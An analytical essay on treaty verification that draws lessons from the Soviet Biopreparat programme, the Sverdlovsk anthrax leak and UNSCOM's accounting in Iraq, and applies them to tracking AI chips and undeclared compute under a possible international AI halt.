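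In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that officially developed medicines and vaccines. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites, some of them garages, workshops or mere cover, and says civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. The Ministry of Defence kept its own laboratories, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran others. Leitenberg puts the total for all four organisations at 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which would start making weapons only if the government expected a major war.

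The programme stayed hidden even though it employed tens of thousands of people. Estimates of its staff vary by a factor of almost two. Davis gives at least 50,000 people for Biopreparat and about 15,000 more for the military laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, also gives a total of 65,000. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in the military laboratories.

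Because the treaty had made the work illegal, the government classified it more highly than nuclear weapons. At mandatory briefings, KGB officers told staff that the United States was secretly doing the same thing. Some found this crude, but they had no way to check it. Soviet officials did visit former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but the health minister complained that the tour was superficial. A treaty with inspectors would have made the KGB's story harder to maintain, since Soviet experts could have looked for an American programme themselves.

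American agencies had also helped to spread the story, using a double agent until 1971 to feed Moscow false reports that American weapons work was continuing. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that this may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg said that, judging from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the false reports had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two statements could both be true if the reports enlarged one branch of a programme that Moscow would have built anyway.

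### Sverdlovsk

Western governments were hardly looking for the programme. After the treaty, they closed intelligence desks and moved specialists to other work. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous".

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow and was closed to most foreigners. The news got out six months later, in October, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths.

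*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents and recounts how analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. The Soviet defence minister had also visited the city. The United States had had this evidence for months, but nobody had a reason to look for it until the rumours arrived.

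The images suggested an emergency but could not establish its cause. In October 1979, CIA analysts thought they had too little evidence to blame a weapons accident. During 1980, they came to consider the case for one compelling, though circumstantial.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In 1988 two Soviet doctors described 96 cases and 64 deaths to American scientists, and attributed every death to eating infected meat. Most of the victims were men, which the Soviet side explained partly by saying that the head of a household got the largest portion.

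The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing supporter of the ban, to examine its evidence. Meselson distrusted the agency's informants, who were mostly repeating what doctors had told them. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time reported nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. After the 1988 presentations, Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

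Meselson still wanted an on-site investigation. The 1988 newsletter that published his *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* also carried a call for both superpowers to open their declared biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

### What the wind showed

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to carry out the investigation he had wanted. His team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993, and published its results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to rebuild the list of victims, starting with the names of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation. They copied names and dates from gravestones and obtained notes on 42 autopsies from local pathologists. They also interviewed relatives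 and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, mainly to learn where each victim had been in early April 1979.

The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77, and marked on a map where each had probably been during the day. Sixty of these locations fell within a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

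Meselson and colleagues worked out the date from the movements of five army reservists and from wind records. The reservists, who lived and worked outside the strip, had started a course at a base inside it on Monday 2 April, and the first patients fell ill two days later. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip on that Monday but not again before the first patients fell ill. For the rest of the month, it blew in that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April.

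American intelligence had therefore been right about the main point, and Meselson had been wrong. But the analysts wrongly assumed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, so they attributed the later deaths to meat from infected cattle. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness, and the last fatal case began about six weeks after the release.

The study didn't show what Compound 19 was doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which could fit permitted work on a vaccine. American analysts thought it was kilograms, too much for such work. Alibek, a senior official who later defected, said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to PBS Frontline, he blamed the leak on workers who forgot to replace a filter. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said in 1992 that the KGB had admitted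 the military was responsible. Six years later a Russian general still denied the military's responsibility and suggested that someone might have staged the outbreak to discredit the site.

Researchers settled where the anthrax had come from by visiting the city twice, after more than a decade of argument over satellite images and second-hand reports. They never had to enter the compound, but they needed residents who were free to talk to them.

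### The defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to Leitenberg and to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Zilinskas gives the date as March 1989, probably by mistake. Britain and the United States already had a good deal of intelligence on the programme, but Pasechnik could describe its scale and purpose from the inside, and his account persuaded their leaders to act.

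Hoffman obtained Kremlin papers that record the Soviet reaction. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. Leitenberg dates this protest to mid-March, but Hoffman has a Soviet official's notes of the meeting and a letter about it that reached President Mikhail Gorbachev the next day.

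In that letter, the Politburo member in charge of military industry gave even Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. How much Gorbachev already knew is disputed. Leitenberg thinks Politburo papers prove that he knew of the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders, but Hoffman considers his role before the letter unclear. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

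The second major defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew more about the organisation than Pasechnik did. Neither man came from the military laboratories, which remain the least understood part of the programme. For instance, Davis says the Soviet Union had long-range missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg says he found no evidence of them.

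### Visitors

Gorbachev invited British and American experts to see Biopreparat, and in January 1991 they visited four of its institutes. The two sides had spent months negotiating the details of the visits, which gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) gives the fullest account. Its author, David Kelly, was a British microbiologist who took part in every visit described below.

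At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories and test chambers by claiming these areas were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff said they worked with smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the grinding machines were for salt. The visitors had little access to documents, and the two sides argued over samples.

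The deception did not reassure the visiting team, which left more suspicious than it had arrived, even though it had little experience of inspections and at most 15 members, including interpreters. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, later confirmed that the hosts had lied. But Kelly concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun".

The Soviet government demanded visits to American sites in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four of them, saw derelict bunkers and equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons programme in reserve.

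Yeltsin privately admitted the Soviet violation to President Bush in early 1992 and banned the programme that April. After further reports from defectors that work was continuing, Britain and the United States pressed for a formal agreement, and the three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement in September 1992. Leitenberg says that it committed Russia to opening its military laboratories. Kelly, in a more detailed summary, says that Russia accepted visits to any non-military site at any time, and that the three governments left access to military sites to later talks.

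The process began with an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. British and American observers came to watch in November 1992 but ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, but the observers thought it had been superficial.

In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams made four more site visits, the most they were allowed, including a return to Obolensk. The Russians defined a site by its legal owner, so a neighbouring building that belonged to another organisation counted as a separate site. The teams could enter it only by giving up one of their four visits. At the three new sites they still found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large hardened production buildings and stricter containment than the current work required.

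Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which admitted the visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger over this contributed to the United States rejecting the draft inspection protocol in 2001. A company in Liverpool had help from government advisers and handled its visit comfortably, so poor preparation may have caused some of the trouble.

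The talks broke down over Russia's military laboratories, which it refused to open. Russia's account of the Soviet programme also fell well short of what the other two governments expected. In 1994 the sides were discussing rules that would limit visits to two days and require agreement in advance on their purpose. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which Washington never answered. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the talks' failure. Kelly also blames Russia's secrecy, but adds that all three governments lost the will to continue and that the return visits had let Moscow turn an investigation into an exchange of accusations.

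Western programmes later paid to convert weapons institutes to civilian research, which gave foreigners better access to Biopreparat. Leitenberg is satisfied that these institutes turned to legitimate work, while Kelly thought that such contacts rarely provided convincing proof. The three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014. PBS Frontline reports that Western inspectors have never been allowed into the one at Sverdlovsk.

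### Could inspectors have caught it?

From 1975 to 1990, the Soviet Union had no inspectors to evade. Nobody had a right to visit a Soviet laboratory, and until 1987 the treaty's members did not even exchange annual reports. These years therefore don't support the conclusion, which some people draw from this history, that a determined government can defeat any inspectors.

The reply is also a little too optimistic. The treaty lacked inspectors partly because Moscow refused them, and if Moscow had been forced to accept them, it would have adapted. Davis writes that the programme's leaders expected arms inspections to become more intrusive and were already working on ways to hide weapons production.

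Declarations alone would probably have exposed little, because the government would have listed Biopreparat's institutes as makers of medicine. But inspectors could have checked those false declarations. At an institute where 85 per cent of the work was secret, they could have asked which medicines it made, who bought them, and why it needed so many staff and such strict containment.

The programme was so big that routine visits would have had a good chance of arousing serious suspicion. Suppose the Soviet Union had declared 500 biological sites, including a dozen major weapons institutes under civilian names, and inspectors had visited 20 at random each year. The Federation of American Scientists counts about a dozen major Biopreparat complexes, but the other numbers are invented. The table shows the chance that at least one visit would have aroused serious suspicion.

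| How often a visit to a weapons institute arouses suspicion | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 14 years (1975 to 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 39% | 92% | Over 99% |
| One time in three | 15% | 55% | 90% |
| One time in ten | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The visits of the 1990s suggest that inspections would raise suspicion fairly often, although those teams knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to look for. Inspectors in 1976 would not have had that information, and they would have been looking for a violation that most Western officials did not expect to find.

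A challenge inspection would have been most useful at Sverdlovsk. By early 1980, the United States had a reason for suspicion and a place to inspect. If inspectors had been able to question doctors, examine autopsy samples and map the victims' homes and workplaces, they could probably have disproved the meat story without entering Compound 19. The Soviet Union might well have refused. Coe and Vaynman argue that a refusal reveals little if the state never agreed to inspections, but breaks the treaty if the state had promised access.

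It is harder to judge whether any of this would have deterred the Soviet government. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil society groups, argues in *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* that even a chance of detection below 5 per cent may deter cheating if checks are regular. The Soviet reaction to the Sverdlovsk accident is discouraging, since Moscow, according to Wampler and Blanton, set up a new facility in a remote part of Kazakhstan to replace the lost production. But Moscow was responding to foreign suspicions, which it could dismiss as propaganda, and it never faced regular inspections.

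The military laboratories are the strongest evidence for the pessimists. Russia kept them closed even after it had admitted the violation, signed an agreement and received foreign visitors at other sites. Inspectors can't clear a site they aren't allowed to enter, even if they can expose cover stories at the sites they visit. Kelly doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

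An AI treaty could run into both problems. A company that sells computing power could use that business to explain its chips, electricity and secrecy, much as Biopreparat used its vaccine work. A government could also let inspectors into every commercial data centre while it trained a forbidden model in a military one. An AI company could send the military a finished model as a file, much as Biopreparat passed its expertise and technology to military laboratories.

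A forbidden AI project might also be much smaller than Biopreparat. If it used one data centre among 500 declared sites, inspectors making 20 random visits a year would have a 4 per cent chance of reaching it that year, compared with a 39 per cent chance of reaching at least one of its sites if it used a dozen.

### A secret kept by the police

The Soviet Union was one of the most heavily policed societies in the world, but surveillance did not stop the forbidden work, because the government that controlled the police had ordered it. The KGB vetted the scientists, misled them about the outside world and took the hospital records in Sverdlovsk. Foreigners couldn't enter the city, and residents had good reason to keep quiet.

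The secret came out through people the police failed to control. Émigrés told a newspaper about the outbreak, and American intelligence heard more from two dentists whose friends were doctors in Sverdlovsk. Pathologists there kept their autopsy notes for thirteen years. Pasechnik had already defected when censorship loosened in 1990 and Soviet journalists began asking what had really happened. More surveillance of Soviet citizens would have made each of these disclosures less likely.

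The Soviet case points against the idea that detecting a violation by a state requires pervasive surveillance, because a government that can watch everyone can use that power to silence the witnesses inspectors need. This is only one programme, however, and a private group hiding from its own government is a different problem.

Insiders still can't be relied on to expose a secret programme. Biopreparat existed for about 15 years before its first senior defector escaped. With 50,000 staff, that would be one senior defection per 750,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 employees would last 1,500 years before a senior employee defected. Most of Biopreparat's staff knew only a small part of the truth and could not easily leave the country, so people in a freer society would probably speak up much sooner. A treaty could make disclosure more likely by protecting whistleblowers,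 but a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong incentive to keep its specialists from reaching foreign inspectors.

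## Tracking essential supplies, from Iraq's growth media to AI chips

Even a programme that no insider exposes has to get supplies. Material accounting compares what a country has made or bought with what it can show it has used or still has. In 1995 UN inspectors used this method to force Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, weeks before a senior defector revealed more.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

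The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to check the declarations and supervise the destruction of the weapons. At first Iraq said it had never had an offensive biological programme. In its 1992 and March 1995 declarations, it admitted only to a small defensive research project with ten staff.

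In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's purchases of equipment and growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kg of media in 1988, according to the UN reports quoted in FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. Iraq said the media were for diagnostic tests in hospitals and that someone had ordered too much by mistake. But by its own figures, its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, and the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years.

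| Growth media | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | about 39,000 |
| Most that hospitals could use in five years (5 × 200) | 1,000 |
| Left without a plausible hospital use | about 38,000 |

At that rate, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use up the order. Hospitals buy media in packs of a kilogram or less, because an open pack soon spoils, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most.

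The excess showed Iraq's explanation was false, but inspectors still had to find out what had happened to the growth media. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) puts the amount unaccounted for at 17 tonnes. If that figure refers to the 1988 order, Iraq could account for about 22 of the 39 tonnes.

UNSCOM combined the accounting with inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqis, and concluded that Iraq had built a factory called Al Hakam to produce biological weapons. Iraq denied this when UNSCOM presented the conclusion to its government in February 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted to having had an offensive programme from 1986 to 1990, but still denied having put any agent into weapons. The United Nations' own chronology, *UNSCOM*, attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production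 figures to explain the missing media.

In August Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, left the country. The government then withdrew its latest declaration, admitted that it had filled weapons, named more agents and sites, and handed over a large collection of documents. The accounting had already helped establish that a programme existed, and Kamel's departure led Iraq to reveal how far it had gone.

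UNSCOM did worse when it relied on Iraq's own totals. In June 1995 it told the Security Council that it understood the missile and chemical programmes well and saw no pattern of concealment behind the remaining doubts, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. The documents that surfaced in August showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years. In a report reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM admitted that it had generally based its favourable conclusions on declarations it took at face value. For the biological programme, by contrast, it could compare Iraq's account with information from other governments.

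### The gaps that were not weapons

Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, although the ceasefire terms required UN supervision. It often claimed that the records no longer existed, but inspectors sometimes found documents it said it didn't have. By January 1999, UNSCOM considered it impossible to draw up a material balance for Iraq's biological weapons program, because it had no reliable figures for how much Iraq had produced or destroyed.

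The starting figures for the chemical balance were also doubtful. In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away and refused to return it.

A month later Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had the duty to disclose because it controlled the information. That rule is sensible for inspectors, but a government that has destroyed both its weapons and its records has no way to prove that it disarmed.

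A successor body, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. The Project on Defense Alternatives lists what inspectors still could not verify, including about 50 missile warheads, 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX and 2,160 kg of growth media, which was less than 6 per cent of the 1988 order. American and British leaders treated gaps like these as evidence of hidden weapons, and their forces invaded in March 2003.

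The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, found no stockpiles of biological weapons but judged that the country had kept the expertise and equipment for research on biological agents until then.

In 1995 the gap far exceeded any civilian need, and it fit what inspectors had learned from Al Hakam and the interviews. By 2003 the remaining quantities were small, and several months of new inspections had found no stockpile. A gap shows only that the figures don't match. Someone may have hidden the goods, destroyed them without a witness, or got the original total wrong.

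### How much Iraq had to reveal

By 1998 UNSCOM's biological monitors covered 91 sites and had tagged 1,335 pieces of equipment. They had cameras at some sites and usually visited without notice. Iraq had to report whenever it acquired, moved or modified equipment that could serve a weapons programme. Ordinary equipment could serve one, so the monitors also covered places like breweries and university laboratories.

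This monitoring was much more intrusive than the chemical treaty's routine inspections, but it covered sites, equipment and the people who worked with them, not private homes or ordinary citizens' messages. The biological monitoring group had just 11 inspectors.

Iraq accepted these terms only after losing a war. The UN also kept its ban on Iraqi oil exports while inspectors were unsatisfied, which affected the whole population. China and the United States would not accept such a regime voluntarily, so an AI treaty would need a form of accounting that works with less access.

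### From lithography machines to servers

AI chips are easier to account for than growth media. They can be counted individually, they carry serial numbers, and training a model doesn't use them up. They are also very difficult to make.

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers, which they then turn into chips. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial supplier. Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies manufacture them, mostly TSMC in Taiwan. Other companies supply memory and build the servers.

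| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered and still in place |
| Chip factories | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers used and working chips produced |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory units sold to chipmakers |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Chips installed, by serial number |
| Owners | Cloud companies, AI developers, resellers | Chips on site, sold or scrapped |

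Chips are easiest to count near the top of the supply chain, where inspectors would deal with a handful of companies. Counting becomes harder after the servers leave the assembler, because the chips can then pass through brokers and small cloud companies in several countries. A registry would therefore record each chip at the factory and require its owners to report any sale, move or breakdown. Like the register of data centres described earlier, it would cover companies but not the people who use their services.

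The balance is then simple:

Chips made − chips verified in place − chips verified destroyed = chips unaccounted for

Suppose factories have made 20 million chips. Inspectors have verified 19.3 million in data centres and watched 500,000 being destroyed. That leaves 200,000, or 1 per cent, unaccounted for. Some of these may be in warehouses or on lorries, and owners may have thrown others away without telling anyone. Iraq's experience is a good reason to insist that inspectors watch chips being scrapped, because nobody can later tell an undocumented disposal from a hidden stock.

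### Small errors in large totals

A gap of 1 per cent is the difference between two very large numbers, so a small error in either can create or hide it. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, and its *Changelog* (2026) records an error it found in April 2026. Epoch had failed to subtract some of one company's chips from a residual category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Inspectors with access to factory records should be more accurate than outsiders, but they would have to be much more accurate to rely on a 1 per cent gap.

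Factory records are also uncertain, because many chips on a wafer don't work. A hypothetical factory that processes 120,000 wafers a year, with 60 large chips on each, makes 3.6 million usable chips if half of them work. If inspectors misjudge the working share by five percentage points, their count will be off by 360,000. To avoid this error, they would need to count finished chips and watch the defective ones being destroyed. They could also check their count against memory sales, since every large AI chip needs several memory units and memory makers know how many they sold.

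Inspectors can reduce the work of verifying chips in place by checking a random sample. If they choose 3,000 servers from the whole registry and find every one where it should be, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent are missing. If 0.1 per cent were missing, the chance of finding all 3,000 would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5 per cent.

This works only if inspectors can identify a server reliably. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee says that an investigation by the news site The Information found that smugglers had deceived people who came to check on their servers. Inspectors would need to test the chip itself as well as look at its label.

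Inspectors also need a reliable count of what already exists. The United Nations reported in June 1995 that UNSCOM could monitor Iraq from a sound base only if it could account for past as well as present capabilities. Factories can register every new chip from the day an agreement begins, but companies have already sold millions without a common register. Inspectors would have to reconstruct those sales from invoices, customs records and visits.

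### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best current test of chip tracking is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China, which began on a large scale in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's.

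Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

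These estimates depend more on the big cases than they appear to. Two alleged schemes account for about 90 per cent of the chips in Epoch's list of diversions. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment states explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations on the list.

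Nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect, and Epoch's estimates range from 10 to 80 per cent. The true total would be ten times what they have found at the low end of that range, but only a quarter more at the high end.

Sales inside China are unusually visible because selling these chips is legal there. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls such data patchy and probably unreliable.

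Trade statistics provide another rough balance. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, as the OPCW's shipment records show, but a gap this large and one-sided deserves investigation.

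This record is a serious warning for a halt, because hundreds of thousands of chips have probably gone missing even though one company designed most of them and the American government wanted to know where they were. But tracking them was harder in one respect than it would be under a treaty, since China never agreed to the American controls and its authorities have no duty to help enforce them. Under a halt, China would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones, and other countries could inspect them.

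### Fifty thousand chips in Singapore's books

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illustrates a balance for a single buyer. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers at its data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

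The gap is 37 per cent of the chips imported. Some could have been in storage or awaiting installation, so the figures don't prove that any went to China. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

*Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had for years assured people that the company's chips were not reaching China illegally. On 1 December 2026 he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in his statement to the Senate, he said only that he had not believed it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that the second version would remain true even if investigators proved the diversion.

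At the Senate hearing, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, but his written statement conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". In the House interview, he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

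Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including three with Megaspeed in their names. Hanson reports that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), last updated on 1 December, says that the Justice Department has not confirmed an investigation and that no charges are public.

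Whatever happened to the chips, a 50,000-chip gap was public for months while Nvidia's chief executive kept vouching for the customer. Nvidia has better records than anyone else, but it also earns money from every sale. Senator Tim Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A practical registry would use the manufacturer's records and have someone else check them.

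### American rules in 2026

US chip rules have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a reposted commentary, says officials have approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent. It also cites a New York Times report that officials cleared sales to a company whose registered address was empty. A licence records where a chip is supposed to go, so an inspector still has to check whether it arrived and stayed there.

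In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipping top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers. According to the commentary, the rule still doesn't control chip rentals. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate has not yet passed it.

Renting is less of a problem for a registry than for export controls, because a rented chip in Malaysia stays there, where inspectors can count it. They would still have to establish what the customer was computing.

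### Asking a chip where it is

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and that the company will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably less than 1 per cent of the AI chips in use.

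The software uses data from the servers and the time that messages take to travel, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer sends the chip a question and gets the reply t milliseconds later, the chip can't be more than 150 × t kilometres away, because the signal has travelled both ways.

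Mainland China is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A reply after 4 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 600 km. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also delay replies from nearby chips. The method works only if the chip has a secret code that nobody can copy, since otherwise a different machine could answer in its place.

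A location check of this kind reveals very little about the computations or the people running them. Data from inside the servers could reveal more, including how busy a site is, so a treaty would need to limit what the software sends. China would also be unlikely to trust a tool that an American company runs for American auditors. The two countries would have to agree on a version that both could examine. Even then, a chip that its owner has switched off or disconnected would stop responding, and inspectors would have to treat it as unaccounted for until someone found it.

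### China's own chips

China also makes AI chips, mainly designed by companies such as Huawei, and a registry that relied on Nvidia and TSMC would miss these chips. China's largest advanced chip factories belong to SMIC, which has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and uses older equipment instead. That limits the number of good chips SMIC can make, but outsiders can't infer the exact number from this limit.

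Epoch's estimates imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Outsiders can check the imports against foreign sales records. For domestic chips, China would supply the figures for both sides of the balance, as Iraq did for the biological balance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government lacks the information to know how China uses its computing power.

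Foreign inspectors would therefore have to work inside Chinese chip factories and count the chips that leave, much as Americans once watched the gate at Votkinsk. China would probably demand the same access to factories that supply the United States. Both governments would have to concede a lot, as would companies that guard their manufacturing secrets closely, but the inspections would cover perhaps a few dozen sites. That number may grow, since American export controls give China a strong reason to build more factories.

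### How small the untracked share could get

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on keeping undeclared compute, meaning AI chips outside the monitored inventory, to a very small share of the world's total. The optimistic end of the group's 80 per cent range for that share is 0.1 per cent. If the share is equally likely to fall above or below that range, the group's estimate implies about a 90 per cent chance that it exceeds 0.1 per cent.

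The 3 per cent that smugglers have moved to China is 30 times the optimistic figure of 0.1 per cent, and they moved it when most buyers had no reason to hide a training run. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a government that joined a deal might declare smuggled chips and might also hide chips it had bought legally. Still, keeping the hidden share near 0.1 per cent would require much better tracking than anyone has yet achieved.

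The consequences depend on the number of chips. The table assumes that the world has 20 million H100s and that a cheater runs all the missing ones together at full speed, which real training runs don't reach.

| Untracked share | Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Computation possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1% | 200,000 | 84 minutes | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
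| 3% | 600,000 | 28 minutes | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |

Even the optimistic figure would leave enough chips to exceed the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft within a day or two, so chip accounting can't verify a ceiling that low by itself. It can limit how far a cheat could exceed the ceiling, and a large secret project would have to collect thousands of stray chips without anyone noticing. Most of the sellers that journalists found in China dealt in dozens, hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time. A government could gather chips much more easily than a private group if it kept back part of its own factories' output.

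The share can also fall without any improvement in security. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and every new chip were registered, the chips from before the registry would make up only about 6 per cent of the world's computing power after three years. But a hidden stock of 200,000 chips could still train the same model, however many registered chips existed elsewhere. Governments that want a halt later have a reason to start the registry now, because at the same rate of growth, a three-year delay would leave them with about 16 times as much unregistered computing power to trace.

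## Finding undeclared data centres

Chips missing from a registry are useful for training only if someone runs them, and running thousands of chips requires a building, electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. One is to establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper focuses on thousands of chips running for months.

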